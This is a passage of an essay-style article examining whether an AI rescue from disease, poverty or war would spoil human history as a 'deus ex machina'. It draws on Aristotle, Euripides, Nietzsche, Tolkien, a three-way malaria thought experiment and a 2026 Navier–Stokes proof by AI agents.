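# The deus ex machina objection to AI solving humanity's problems

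## The objection and its premises

The deus ex machina objection is that if a superhuman artificial intelligence ended humanity's oldest problems, such as disease, poverty or war, human history would be worse in at least one respect, even if every living person were better off. "Superhuman" means only that the system outperforms the best humans at the problem in question. The objection applies a standard from the criticism of plays to real events, so most of the dispute over it is philosophical rather than technical.

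A deus ex machina, Latin for "god from the machine", is a resolution that a writer brings in from outside the plot. In ancient Greek theatres, the machine was a crane that lowered the actor playing a god onto the stage, or a riser that lifted him through a trapdoor. The god then settled whatever the human characters could not. More than half of the surviving tragedies of Euripides end with such a device. In his *Medea*, the heroine escapes from her husband in a dragon-drawn chariot sent by her grandfather, the sun god. Later writers used the device without gods. In William Golding's *Lord of the Flies*, the stranded boys survive because a naval officer happens to be passing. Critics have mostly thought the device a fault, going back to Aristotle, who wanted a plot's resolution to come from the plot itself.

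### What AI companies promise

The comparison with AI depends on someone expecting AI to rescue people, and the people who run the leading laboratories say openly that they do. In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public for the first time. In a video for investors, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", and spoke of an "age of miracles". *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reported the video and a letter in which the company's seven founders added rare genetic diseases and "the major infectious diseases", which include malaria, to the list of diseases AI might cure. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei said that advanced AI could help lift people out of poverty, according to Mint's *As Anthropic IPO debuts,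 founders see AI accelerating medical breakthroughs, transforming lives*.

Anthropic's rivals talk in much the same way. In his early 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, imagined a world "where we cure all diseases". By July 2026 he was telling a podcast audience that OpenAI was close to creating "a genie that can grant any wish", though NDTV Profit's *A Genie That Can Grant Any Wish* adds that he expected people to keep deciding which problems to solve. Elon Musk has gone further on economics, predicting that money will not matter in 2036. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Rejects Elon Musk's AI Utopia* reports that Altman disagreed, named the concentration of wealth as one of his greatest worries about AI, and doubted that the technology would "just magically solve wealth inequality".

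The promise that AI will solve humanity's problems is weakest on war. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei was confident about disease and hopeful about poverty, but saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour peace. He argued that human conflict is adversarial and that AI can help both sides. The objection therefore applies most clearly to medicine, where he was most confident.

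Many people who work in medicine do not believe the timetable. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years* quotes Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of the drug maker Vertex, dismissing such forecasts as "complete BS". He said Vertex had tried about 50 AI companies on 10,000 drug compounds and none had produced a working drug on its own. Drug makers also point out that trials in animals and people, rather than the search for a promising molecule, take up most of the ten to twelve years that a new medicine needs. These serious doubts concern whether the rescue will happen, which is a separate question from whether it would be a good way for the story to go.

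### Three complaints that use the same phrase

Commentators soon compared AI to the deus ex machina of theater. *Machina deus*, a commentary on Amodei's 2024 essay, reads the essay's closing lines as a call to create new gods now that people can no longer appeal to the old ones. But writers who call AI a deus ex machina often make quite different complaints.

The most common premise is that hoping for an AI rescue is wishful thinking. Karpf, in *On the miraculous tradition in silicon*, is willing to believe that the technologies of the far future will be remarkable, but he sees no good reason to count on an invention arriving in the near term, just when things look worst. He calls that hope "a literal deus ex machina for the story we are all living through". Anja Kaspersen and Kobi Leins, writing for the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, apply the computer scientist Joseph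 Weizenbaum's term "magical thinking" to much of the investment in AI. They think many of the products on sale use data and computing power on problems that trained people could solve better and more cheaply. *Why we can't align AI until we align ourselves*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly describes faith in a saviour "built of silicon and code" as a comforting way to mistake hard human problems for computational ones.

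A different complaint is that the AI expected to rescue humanity may itself be dangerous. Kaspersen and Leins also touch on this when they warn against putting AI into critical functions before the people around it understand its limits. AI laboratories raise the complaint too. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his doubt that existing social and political systems have the maturity to use it. LBC's *AI can help cure cancer, Anthropic suggests in filing* notes that Anthropic's share prospectus raised the possibility of cures but also drew investors' attention to the view that AI "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

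The complaint that gives the deus ex machina objection its name is that even a successful rescue would spoil something. Karpf's doubt would disappear if the miracle arrived on time, and critics who fear the rescuer would eventually relax if the system proved safe, but neither outcome would answer this objection. The discussion from here on therefore assumes that the rescue works and is safe, and that its benefits reach the people who need them. That is a lot to assume, given what Lauterbach, Leiden and Altman have said, but without it the objection gets mixed up with worries that have nothing to do with plots.

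Amodei imagines a critic who asks how humans will have meaning once AIs do everything, a question that is easy to confuse with the objection. He answers that a task does not become meaningless because an AI could do it better, since most people are not the best in the world at anything and do not much mind. He also thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. This exchange is about how people would live afterwards, while the objection is about how the hardship ended. Someone who holds the objection could agree that people in a world without disease would find meaning in difficult projects and friends, and still regret that no human had beaten the diseases.

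### The argument in six steps

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. A story is worse if something that does not grow out of its plot resolves its central difficulty.
2. Human history resembles a story, and the difficulty in that story is humanity's hardships.
3. A superhuman AI that ended those hardships would be a resolution that does not grow out of the plot.
4. What makes a story worse in this way makes real events worse too.
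5. So an AI rescue would make human history worse in one respect.
6. So humanity should refuse the rescue, or delay it.

Step 5 follows from steps 1 to 4. Step 6 needs an additional premise and is discussed further below.

Premise 1 is a claim about art. Most readers have some sympathy with it, since most have felt cheated by an ending. But for the objection to work, the premise must be true of more than clumsy endings. If some outside resolutions leave a play no worse, a defender of the objection has to show that an AI rescue would resemble the ones that make a play worse.

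Premise 2 is easy to attack. History has no author and no identifiable last act. Its hardships are not a single difficulty either, since ending malaria would not end war. A sceptic could add that people turn the past into stories only afterwards, when they choose where to begin and what to leave out. If the sceptic is right that history has no plot, nothing can come from outside the plot, and the objection fails. Premise 2 can still be granted for the sake of argument, and it is less strange if it claims only a modest resemblance between history and a story. People have struggled against certain hardships for many generations, each generation has built on what earlier ones tried, and when a hardship ends, its end either results from that struggle or comes from outside it.

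Premise 3 is open to dispute because an AI may not count as an outsider. Human engineers would build it and train it on what humans have written, whereas the Greek gods did not owe their existence to the characters they rescued.

Premise 4, the transfer, is that the faults of stories also do harm when they occur in history. It is easy to confuse with premise 2, but a person can accept one and reject the other. History might have the shape of a story, with a long struggle and an end to it, without being made worse by the things that make stories worse. For example, the police catching the murderer on the first day would ruin a thriller but is welcome in life. Defending the transfer requires something like narrative value, which is the value events have because of how they are connected in a life or a history, beyond how good each moment is. Someone who thinks that only lived welfare matters,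 meaning how well the lives of actual people go for them, will want to know who is harmed by the bad plot.

The gap between steps 5 and 6 matters as much as any of the premises. Step 5 is a pro tanto claim, meaning that it counts against the rescue in one respect but other considerations may outweigh it. A scar counts against an operation, for example, but hardly anyone refuses a life-saving operation because of the scar. Similarly, a person could accept step 5, feel some regret about how history had gone, and still switch the machine on without hesitating.

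Step 6 is the stronger conclusion, and it needs the further premise that the damage to the story outweighs what people would suffer without the rescue or while waiting for it. Refusing the rescue means giving up the cure unless humans find it themselves. The harm from delay depends on the length of the wait. Amodei guessed in 2024 that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five or ten. If he is even roughly right, letting human scientists get there first could mean waiting for decades. Much shorter waits can matter too. At the share launch, Amodei recalled that he and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, lost their father to a disease that became curable two years later.

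The two conclusions need such different support that a reply may refute one without refuting the other. The benefit to the sick is a strong answer to step 6, but it does not show that step 5 is false, because a defender of step 5 already accepts that the sick are better off with the cure.

### Malaria, ended in three ways

A single example makes the premises easier to test. Suppose that malaria ends, and that it ends in one of these ways:

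- (a) A human campaign ends it. Scientists develop better drugs and vaccines without AI, governments and charities pay for them, and health workers go from village to village for years until there are no more cases.
- (b) Researchers who use AI tools end it. They choose malaria as their target and use AI to design a vaccine that works after one dose. They test it, and health workers deliver it.
- (c) An autonomous system that nobody directs ends it. The system picks malaria without anyone's asking, designs a genetic change that spreads through wild mosquitoes and wipes them out, and arranges the laboratory work and the release. Most people hear about it when the cases stop.

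The number of lives saved is the same in all three. Suppose the disease also ends in the same year and the survivors live equally well afterward.

People have already done or proposed things close to each of the three. Campaigns like (a) eliminated smallpox in the 1970s. Amodei explains that malaria has been hard to eradicate partly because people need treatment each time they catch it. A one-dose vaccine would make the logistics much simpler. Genetically changing mosquitoes would simplify them further, because it needs only "one or a few centralized actions", while a campaign has to treat millions of people individually.

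The companies mostly describe something between (b) and (c). In CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks*, the molecular biologist Neerav Kaushal compared the search for a cancer drug to a descent from a mountain, in which AI helps researchers find the right valley and get there sooner. This fits (b), because people still do the research. Amodei wants more. He calls it a misconception to think of AI in biology as a tool for analysing data, and he has in mind a "virtual biologist" that designs and runs experiments and tells humans which ones to carry out. Someone still gives the virtual biologist its task, and it asks questions when the task is unclear. Altman's genie also waits for a wish. In *Three Observations*, Altman calls advanced AI "just another tool" in one sense and, in another, the start of something for which it is hard not to say "this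 time it's different".

So (c) is a purer case than anything Amodei or Altman describes, which is why it is included. If the objection fails against a system that chose the problem and solved it with nobody in charge, it will also fail against researchers with better software. If it succeeds against (c), the next question is how much human direction is needed before the objection no longer applies, and (b) is the case to examine.

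Holding the number of lives equal is artificial and helps the objection. In practice, the main attraction of (c) would be speed, because ending malaria sooner means fewer children die. Without that advantage, a reader can prefer (a) to (c) without accepting more deaths. A reader who still has no such preference, and would be just as glad if the mosquitoes disappeared as if the health workers succeeded, already has grounds to doubt premise 4.

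## What Aristotle objected to in the god from the machine

Premise 1 of the objection, that a story is worse if its resolution does not grow out of its plot, goes back to a few lines in Aristotle's *Poetics*, a short treatise on tragedy and epic from the fourth century BC. Aristotle objected to what causes certain scenes, a narrower complaint than its reputation suggests. He had nothing against gods on stage, and some of the plots he admired most end happily.

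### The crane

The Greek word for the crane was *mechane*. Later building work destroyed or buried most of the theatre in Athens where Euripides competed, so Mastronarde (1990), in *Actors on High*, reconstructs the crane mainly from the plays' scripts. The stage building was probably one storey high with a flat roof. The crane probably stood behind it, and its operators swung an actor up and over into view. The actor wore a harness or stood on a trapeze, and could hang there for a whole scene or come down on the roof. The crane could carry two people, or one person with a large prop, such as a winged horse or the giant dung beetle in Aristophanes' comedy *Peace*. A god could also walk out onto the roof, which was useful in smaller theatres that had no crane.

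Some modern scholars find the crane too absurd for serious drama. Mastronarde thinks the original audience accepted it as a convention, and that the height and sudden arrival showed them how different a god was from the humans below. In many of these scenes, a character is about to do irreparable harm and the god arrives to forbid it.

Aristotle was writing about a century after Euripides staged *Medea* in 431 BC, and he seems to have used *mechane* for any supernatural intervention. Mastronarde therefore does not treat Aristotle's remark about *Medea* as proof that Euripides used a crane in the play. Aristotle's other example comes from an epic poem, which has no stage.

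### What a resolution has to do

The passage is in chapter 15, in a discussion of character. Aristotle has just said that characters should do what people of their kind would necessarily or probably do, and that events should follow one another in the same way. He then applies this to the resolution, which he defines in chapter 18 as everything from the start of the change of fortune to the end. The resolution "should come from the plot itself", in the translation in Sententiae Antiquae's *Against the Deus ex Machina*.

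An event follows by necessity or probability if earlier events and the nature of the characters made it inevitable or likely. In chapter 10 Aristotle distinguishes between an event that happens after others and one that happens because of them. He also says that an incident belongs in a plot only if the rest would not hold together without it. He thinks the worst plots are the episodic ones, whose scenes follow one another for no particular reason.

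Aristotle welcomes surprise under this rule. He says in chapter 9 that tragedy has its strongest effect when things happen "unexpectedly but at the same time consequentially". In Sophocles' *Oedipus the King*, a messenger brings news that he expects to relieve Oedipus of his fears, but it reveals who Oedipus really is and ruins him. Aristotle even accepts some chance events, provided they look designed. He mentions a murderer in Argos who died when a statue of his victim, Mitys, fell on him. The murder did not make the statue fall, but Aristotle thinks a story of this kind is better than one about an ordinary accident. So an event can also satisfy an audience by fitting what came before, even if nothing earlier caused it.

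Aristotle then allows the device for matters outside the drama. A god may report a past that no human in the play could know about, or foretell the future, since people believe that gods see everything. Much of what Euripides' gods do fits this exception. In *Hippolytus*, for example, the goddess Artemis appears after the disaster and saves nobody, but she tells Theseus that the son he cursed was innocent and promises the dying Hippolytus that people will honour him after his death.

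### Medea's chariot and the Greek ships

Medea has given up her home for Jason, who then leaves her to marry the daughter of the king of Corinth. She sends the bride a poisoned robe, which kills the bride and the king, and then she kills her own two sons to hurt Jason further. He is trying to get through the palace doors when she appears above him in a chariot with their sons' bodies. She refuses to let him touch them and leaves for Athens.

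Aristotle does not explain why he picked this scene, but he probably objected to how Medea escapes. Aegeus, the king of Athens, has promised to shelter her if she can reach his city on her own. The audience therefore has reason to wonder how a foreigner who has just killed the king of Corinth will get out of the city, and Euripides answers with a flying chariot that no character has mentioned.

This is an odd precedent for the objection to AI, because Medea has just murdered her children when the chariot carries her off, so her rescue can hardly count as a reward for virtue. Mastronarde reads her position on the roof, where gods usually appear, as a sign that her revenge has made her inhuman. A spectator who finds the ending hard to bear may well be reacting to who escapes rather than how. If Medea had arranged for a ship in the first scene, her escape would satisfy Aristotle's rule but would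 be just as horrible.

The other example is from book 2 of Homer's *Iliad*. After nine years of war at Troy, the Greek commander Agamemnon tests his army's spirit by proposing that they all go home. The soldiers take him at his word and run for the ships. Homer says they would have got home, against fate, if the goddess Hera had not sent Athena to stop them. Athena finds Odysseus and tells him to hold the men back. He reasons with the officers and hits the common soldiers with a staff. A god starts this intervention, but a human carries out most of it, and it keeps the war going. Without it, most of the men who die in the following 22 books would have lived.

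In both scenes, human actions create a difficulty, and something that doesn't result from those actions removes it. A defender of the objection can extend that principle to a benevolent rescue, but Aristotle's examples don't support the extension, because neither shows a superior power ending people's misery.

### Disasters averted in time

Aristotle seems to contradict himself about happy endings. In chapter 13 he says the best tragedy shows someone neither outstandingly good nor wicked falling from good fortune to bad through a serious error. He defends Euripides against critics who disliked his unhappy endings. He considers plots like that of the *Odyssey*, in which the good characters end well and the bad ones badly, second best, and blames their popularity on the weakness of audiences.

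In chapter 14 he asks how a playwright should handle a terrible deed within a family, and ranks the options from worst to best:

1. Someone is about to kill a relative knowingly, and does not do it.
2. Someone kills a relative knowingly, as Medea does.
3. Someone kills a relative in ignorance and finds out later, as Oedipus does.
4. Someone is about to kill a relative in ignorance, and finds out in time.

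Aristotle's examples of the fourth include Euripides' lost play *Cresphontes*, in which Merope recognises her son just before she kills him, and *Iphigenia among the Taurians*, in which a priestess discovers that the stranger due for sacrifice is her brother Orestes. He therefore ranks plots in which the killing is averted above the plot of Oedipus, whom he used in chapter 13 as a model of the tragic hero.

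The contradiction is known as the metabasis paradox, from the Greek word for a change of fortune. In the 1760s, the German critic Gotthold Ephraim Lessing proposed that chapter 13 is about the best overall change of fortune and chapter 14 about the best treatment of a single terrible deed, and that the two need not coincide. This removes the formal contradiction, but some awkwardness remains because the recognition in *Iphigenia* turns the story towards a happy ending.

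The objection's use of Aristotle does not depend on which solution is right. In chapter 14 he plainly ranks averted disasters first, and he cares how someone averts them. In *Iphigenia*, a letter prevents the disaster. The priestess wants to send it home, and in case it gets lost she recites it aloud in front of the brother it is addressed to. Aristotle calls her wish to send a letter "entirely probable" and counts this among the best recognition scenes.

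The same play also contains a god from the machine. The brother and sister escape by sea, but a wave drives their ship back towards the shore, and Athena has to appear and order the local king to let them go. When Aristotle outlines the plot in chapter 17, he stops where the recognition saves Orestes and leaves Athena out, perhaps because he thought her scene lay outside the essential story. He still repeatedly used the play as an example of good construction, despite this ending.

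### Gods as excuses

The comic playwright Antiphanes, also writing in the fourth century BC, thought the device was lazy. In a fragment quoted in Sententiae Antiquae's *Tragedy is Easier than Comedy* (2017), he complains that tragic poets have it easy because everyone already knows their stories. When they run out of things to say, they raise the crane as if lifting a little finger, and the audience is content. Comic poets have to invent everything, and spectators hiss them if they leave anything out. This is a rival's complaint rather than a theory of plot, but it is some evidence that ordinary theatregoers did not mind the device.

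Philosophers turned the crane into a metaphor for bad explanations. In Plato's *Cratylus*, Socrates tries to explain what makes the most basic words right for the things they name. He says he could copy the tragic poets, who bring in gods when they are stuck, and declare that the gods chose these words. But he dismisses this as an excuse for not having a reason.

Aristotle made a similar charge in his *Metaphysics* against Anaxagoras, a philosopher of the previous century who taught that Mind had set the universe in order. Aristotle says that Anaxagoras uses Mind as a stage machine, dragging it in when he cannot say why something must be as it is and explaining everything else by other causes. He objected to using Mind only to fill gaps, not to Mind as a cause. Shortly before this passage, he had said that the first person to see intelligence at work in nature looked like a sober man among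 babblers.

This helps explain the complaint about *Medea*, because the flying chariot could have got Medea out of almost anywhere, including a prison or an island, and so has no particular connection with the problem that Euripides spent the play creating. By contrast, even if the undirected system in case (c) ended malaria, scientists could trace how the genetic change spread and why the cases stopped. The cure would then be properly explained, but answering the objection also requires settling whether the system itself came from outside the plot.

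The Roman poet Horace proposed a more permissive rule. His *Art of Poetry*, from about 19 BC, advises playwrights to keep gods out of the action unless the plot reaches a difficulty worthy of a god's help. A quarrel over a dowry would not qualify. Horace does not say which difficulties would, but if any do, a disease that has killed people for thousands of years must be a strong candidate. A reader who follows Horace therefore has little reason to apply premise 1 to malaria.

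### Nietzsche on false consolation

Nietzsche attacked the device on different grounds in *The Birth of Tragedy* (1872). He thought that early Greek tragedy, with its chorus and music, gave spectators a "metaphysical comfort" that did not depend on things turning out well for the hero. They watched the hero's destruction and felt that life itself, underneath all individual lives, was powerful and indestructible.

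In section 17 of *The Birth of Tragedy*, Nietzsche argues that later playwrights lost metaphysical comfort, needed something to replace it, and used the deus ex machina. Their hero suffers for long enough and then gets a splendid marriage or some sign of divine favour. Nietzsche compares him to a gladiator who wins his freedom after many wounds.

Nietzsche resents the idea that a reward can make up for suffering, or that a happy outcome is the kind of answer suffering needs. Obeying Aristotle's rule would therefore not satisfy him. He would find a wedding that followed from the plot with perfect probability as false as one that a god arranged.

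He also applied the complaint to modern life, which makes him the objection's closest precursor. He wrote that scientific culture has its own deus ex machina, "the god of machines and crucibles", and believes that knowledge can correct the world. People who doubt that AI will cure all diseases might find this prophetic.

But Nietzsche's complaint is too broad to support the objection, because it applies to vaccines and drug trials as much as to autonomous machines. The health workers who end malaria village by village in case (a) offer the same earthly comfort as the system in (c), so he gives no reason to prefer one to the other, which the objection needs. His complaint also depends on his claim that tragedy once offered a deeper, metaphysical comfort. In a preface he added in 1886, he mocked his younger self's longing for that comfort and told his readers to learn the comforts of this world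 first.

### In defence of Euripides

Some classicists think the case against Euripides is unfair. Akinboye, of the University of Ibadan, uses *Medea*, *Hippolytus* and *Ion* to defend him against both Aristotle and Aristotle's modern followers. The best evidence for this view is that the gods in these plays are usually involved in the plot long before the end. *Hippolytus* opens with the goddess Aphrodite announcing that she will destroy the hero because he scorns her. When Artemis, the goddess he worships, appears at the end, she belongs to a conflict the audience has known about from the start. In *Ion*, the god Hermes explains at the start that Apollo is the boy's father, and Athena comes at the end to confirm it on Apollo's behalf.

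Even the chariot in *Medea* has some preparation. Medea says early on that she is descended from the Sun. The robe that kills the princess came from him, and just before the children die the chorus begs him to stop their mother. Mastronarde takes Medea's flight through the air as a sign that the gods are complicit in her revenge, and a spectator who noticed the earlier references would have good reason to agree.

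Aristotle could answer that Medea's ancestry makes the chariot possible without making it likely. The Sun did nothing when the chorus prayed to him, and nobody in the play gives a reason for him to act now. This seems right as far as it goes, since a god can be part of a story from the beginning without having done anything that leads to the ending.

Euripides' *Orestes* is the clearest example. Apollo is already central to the plot, since he ordered Orestes to kill his mother. In the last scene, Orestes stands on the palace roof with a sword at the throat of his cousin Hermione, threatening to burn the palace down. Apollo appears and tells him to marry her, and everyone obeys. Nothing in the human quarrel leads to this outcome. Mastronarde points out that Orestes has been trying to play the god himself, standing where gods stand and giving orders, and that the arrival of a real god exposes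 his failure. If Euripides wanted that contrast, he made the ending abrupt on purpose, and it is a mistake to call the abruptness a fault.

### Tolkien's joyful turn

J. R. R. Tolkien most valued in fairy tales something close to what Aristotle treated as a weakness in tragedy. In *On Fairy-Stories*, he coined the word "eucatastrophe", or good catastrophe, for the moment when a tale that seems to be heading for disaster suddenly turns to joy. He calls it "a sudden and miraculous grace: never to be counted on to recur", using a religious term for an unearned gift, and considers it the highest function of a fairy tale.

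Tolkien also applied the idea outside fiction. At the end of the essay he describes the birth of Christ as the eucatastrophe of human history. On this Christian view, the best thing that ever happened was a rescue by a higher power. Readers who do not share his faith can still see that many people have found this story deeply satisfying, which is a difficulty for a premise that relies on how readers respond to endings.

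Tolkien did not think that just any rescue would do. As the Tolkien Estate explains, the turn works only if disaster has been a believable prospect. Tolkien adds that its effect depends on the whole story around it. One of his examples is the Scottish tale *The Black Bull of Norroway*, in which a girl works for seven years and climbs a hill of glass before the man she loves hears her and turns to her. Much of the joy comes from those seven years. In a 1958 letter, Tolkien called the giant eagles that carry his own heroes to safety a dangerous "machine" and said that he had used them sparingly.

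The two men were partly talking about different kinds of story. Aristotle says in chapter 14 that people should look to tragedy only for the pleasure proper to it, which comes from pity and fear. A fairy tale offers other pleasures, so a rule that protects tragedy may damage a fairy tale.

### What premise 1 can fairly claim

Premise 1 is too strong as a claim about all stories. Fairy tales are an exception, and *Orestes* is probably another. It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that a resolution nothing has prepared for is a fault in stories whose interest lies in how events follow from what people do, such as many tragedies and most detective novels. Anyone who wants to apply the premise to human history has to argue that history resembles these stories rather than fairy tales, and also that rules for drama apply to real life.

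The weaker version does not treat help from a superior being as a fault in itself. Athena helps Odysseus throughout the *Odyssey*, and Aristotle still held up the poem's construction as a model for other poets. His summary of its essential plot includes a god, Poseidon, who keeps Odysseus from getting home. The weaker version also applies to human rescuers. The naval officer in *Lord of the Flies* is an ordinary man, but nothing earlier in the plot prepares for his arrival.

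Aristotle's standard does not always rank human victories above those of machines. Suppose a chemist stumbled on a cure for malaria while trying to make a better paint. By that standard, this would be a poor resolution, worse than a cure from an AI that people had spent decades building for the purpose. Anyone making the objection therefore has to show that what people did beforehand failed to prepare for the rescue, not just that the AI is more capable than the people it helps.

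## Whether an AI that humans built is an outside rescuer

The obvious reply to premise 3 is that people build AI, so any cure it finds has decades of human work behind it. Tanya Klowden, who comes from the study of art, and the mathematician Terence Tao take roughly this view in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026). They describe AI as a natural evolution of the tools people have always used to create and spread ideas. The philosopher John Gray agrees that AI is a human creation but finds this less reassuring. In *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, he compares AI systems to visiting aliens that are "of our own making".

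Both descriptions can be right, because a rescuer can be outside in one sense and inside in another.

### Four senses of "outside"

A rescue can come from outside the human plot in any of these ways:

- by origin, if the rescuer does not owe its existence or abilities to people;
- by lack of preparation, if nothing people did earlier made the rescue likely;
- by lack of direction, if no person chose the goal or steered the work;
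- by lack of understanding, if no person can explain why the result works.

Aristotle objected to Medea's chariot mainly because the plot had not prepared for it. The reply that people build AI is about where the rescuer comes from. The table shows whether several rescues, including the three imagined ends to malaria, count as outside in each sense.

| Rescue | Origin | Preparation | Direction | Understanding |
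|---|---|---|---|---|
| A modern vaccine | inside | inside | inside | inside |
| A benevolent alien with a cure | outside | outside | outside | depends on what it explains |
| A lucky discovery | inside | outside | partly inside | usually inside, later |
| A protein-structure predictor | inside | inside | inside | partly inside |
| Malaria (a), a human campaign | inside | inside | inside | inside |
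| Malaria (b), researchers with AI tools | inside | inside | inside | mostly inside |
| Malaria (c), an undirected system | inside | disputed | outside | outside at first |

Edward Jenner vaccinated a boy against smallpox in 1796, about a century before anyone identified a virus. He knew that the procedure worked but had little idea why. Hardly anyone thinks of his vaccine as a deus ex machina, so a lack of understanding is probably not enough to make a rescue an outside one. Nor does understanding make a rescue an inside one, because the alien's cure would still come from outside even if the alien explained it so clearly that every medical student followed it.

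The chemist who finds a malaria drug while trying to make better paint is human and directed her own work, but she was aiming at something else. Lucky discoveries rarely depend on luck alone. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a stray mould was killing his bacteria, but he had spent years looking for substances that kill bacteria, and an Oxford team later spent a long time turning penicillin, which the mould produced, into a medicine.

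Demis Hassabis's team at Google DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, which biologists had treated as a grand challenge for 50 years. People chose the problem and trained AlphaFold on structures that laboratory scientists had determined one by one since the 1950s. AlphaFold does not supply a theory of how the chain folds, so human understanding of folding remains incomplete. Apart from that gap, it is as much a part of the history of biology as the microscope, and Hassabis calls AI a "meta-tool".

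The verdicts differ most on the undirected system in (c). People built it, so it is inside by origin, but nobody asked it to end malaria or steered it, and at first nobody understands what has happened.

It is harder to judge whether the rescue was prepared. Decades of computer science and malaria research made it possible, but Aristotle could object that they didn't make it likely, just as being the Sun's granddaughter didn't make Medea's rescue likely. But AI companies have been announcing for years that their systems will cure diseases, and an audience that heard that many announcements in the first act of a play wouldn't call the ending unprepared. The best argument for calling (c) unprepared is that the companies announced a different kind of system, one that works on the problems people give it.

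The fact that humans built AI does not settle the dispute by itself. Parents have a child and teach her to speak, but if she proves a theorem at 30, the theorem is not theirs. Similarly, AI is part of human history because humans built it, but that does not make everything it does a human deed. A defender of the objection can therefore concede that people built the system and base premise 3 on the lack of human direction.

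The answer also depends on who counts as an insider. For a family in rural Mali, a vaccine from a European laboratory comes from outside, and they had no say in it. If only the efforts of the people who suffer count, much of modern medicine is already an outside rescue. The objection works only if all of humanity is the main character. A few thousand engineers in California then count as insiders, though some people in Mali will find that definition too broad.

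### Whose achievement the cure would be

Direction matters partly because it affects who deserves credit. In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement consists of a difficult process that competently causes a product. She explains difficulty in terms of effort, so the same piece of music can be difficult for a beginner and easy for a professional. Competence requires the person to know enough about how her actions bring about the result. Someone who digs holes at random for years and strikes oil has worked hard but has not competently caused the find.

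The researchers in (b) pass this test because they judge the designs the AI proposes and know what each step contributes. The result is clearly their achievement, though it may be a smaller one than the campaign in (a) because the AI spares them some of the effort.

The builders of the system in (c) have achieved something too, since building it would be extremely difficult and they would need to know what they were doing. It is much less clear that they have achieved the end of malaria, because they did not know the system would choose malaria and could not have said how it would proceed. It is also unclear whether the system itself achieved it, because Bradford's account requires effort, which is different from using electricity, and nobody knows whether a computer program makes any. If the system makes no effort, the end of malaria is nobody's achievement, even though thousands of people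 contributed to it.

Danaher and Nyholm (2020) called this kind of situation an "achievement gap" in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, where they argued that achievement is a large part of what makes work meaningful. In what ethicists call a responsibility gap, it may be unclear whom to blame when an autonomous machine does harm. An achievement gap is the reverse, in that it may be unclear whom to praise when the machine does something good. A reply, *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, agrees that automation threatens meaningful work but finds the idea of a gap much less worrying, arguing that the idea rests on several conceptual ambiguities.

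Missing out on one achievement is different from achieving less overall. People who no longer have to fight malaria could attempt other difficult things, and the total number of human achievements might even rise. This is a good answer to someone worried about meaningful work, but it does not answer the objection, which concerns how this particular hardship ended.

Another answer is that the decision to build the system and let it run is a human act, and so belongs to the plot. That is true, but it may not be enough to answer the objection. If the Sun had answered the chorus's prayer in *Medea*, the rescue would have followed from something the characters did, but the audience would still have called it the god's work. Building an AI is more than praying, because the builders understand a good deal about how their work gives the system its abilities, and they can test it. But their instructions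 can be as vague as a prayer. Someone who asks for a one-dose malaria vaccine contributes much more to what happens next than someone who asks an AI to make the world better.

### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

Mathematicians got a real case to argue about on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced an answer to a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The question is whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI said that a singularity can form, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which is one of the versions the institute accepts.

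According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the work began on 1 September, when its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. They set groups of AI agents, copies of an unreleased model that could exchange messages and run code, to work on all the open problems. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. This led the researchers to think Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents over from the other problems and showed them the new result. They also encouraged different groups to try different approaches and passed the best ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started.

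People chose the problem and managed the search, while the agents supplied the mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the agents "autonomous" and "under their direction" in the same sentence, and both descriptions are fair.

The result was also expected, and two other researchers were already close to it. Martin Hairer, a mathematician in Lausanne, told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next prize problem to be solved. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked for almost a year with both companies' AI tools and made a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI later realised that the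 rumour that had prompted it to start work was about them.

Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew more about his and Alpöge's approach than it has admitted. The pair had put all their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI product, and he says he got no answer when he asked whether the model had trained on them. He also says that OpenAI offered him a place on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for a competitor. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release. It says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It acknowledges that they came first on a neighbouring problem and says the proofs differ significantly. Nobody outside the company can check most of this. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) notes that the dispute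 leaves researchers wondering whether they can safely use such tools on unpublished work.

The more the agents in this dispute relied on Buckmaster and Alpöge's work, the worse OpenAI's conduct looks, and the less the proof resembles a rescue from outside. It is hard to accuse an AI of plagiarism and also complain that its results have nothing to do with human efforts. Klowden and Tao had already asked whether ordinary citation can handle a result with hundreds or thousands of hidden contributors. If it can't, some AI results will seem less dependent on human work than they are.

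### What outsiders have checked since

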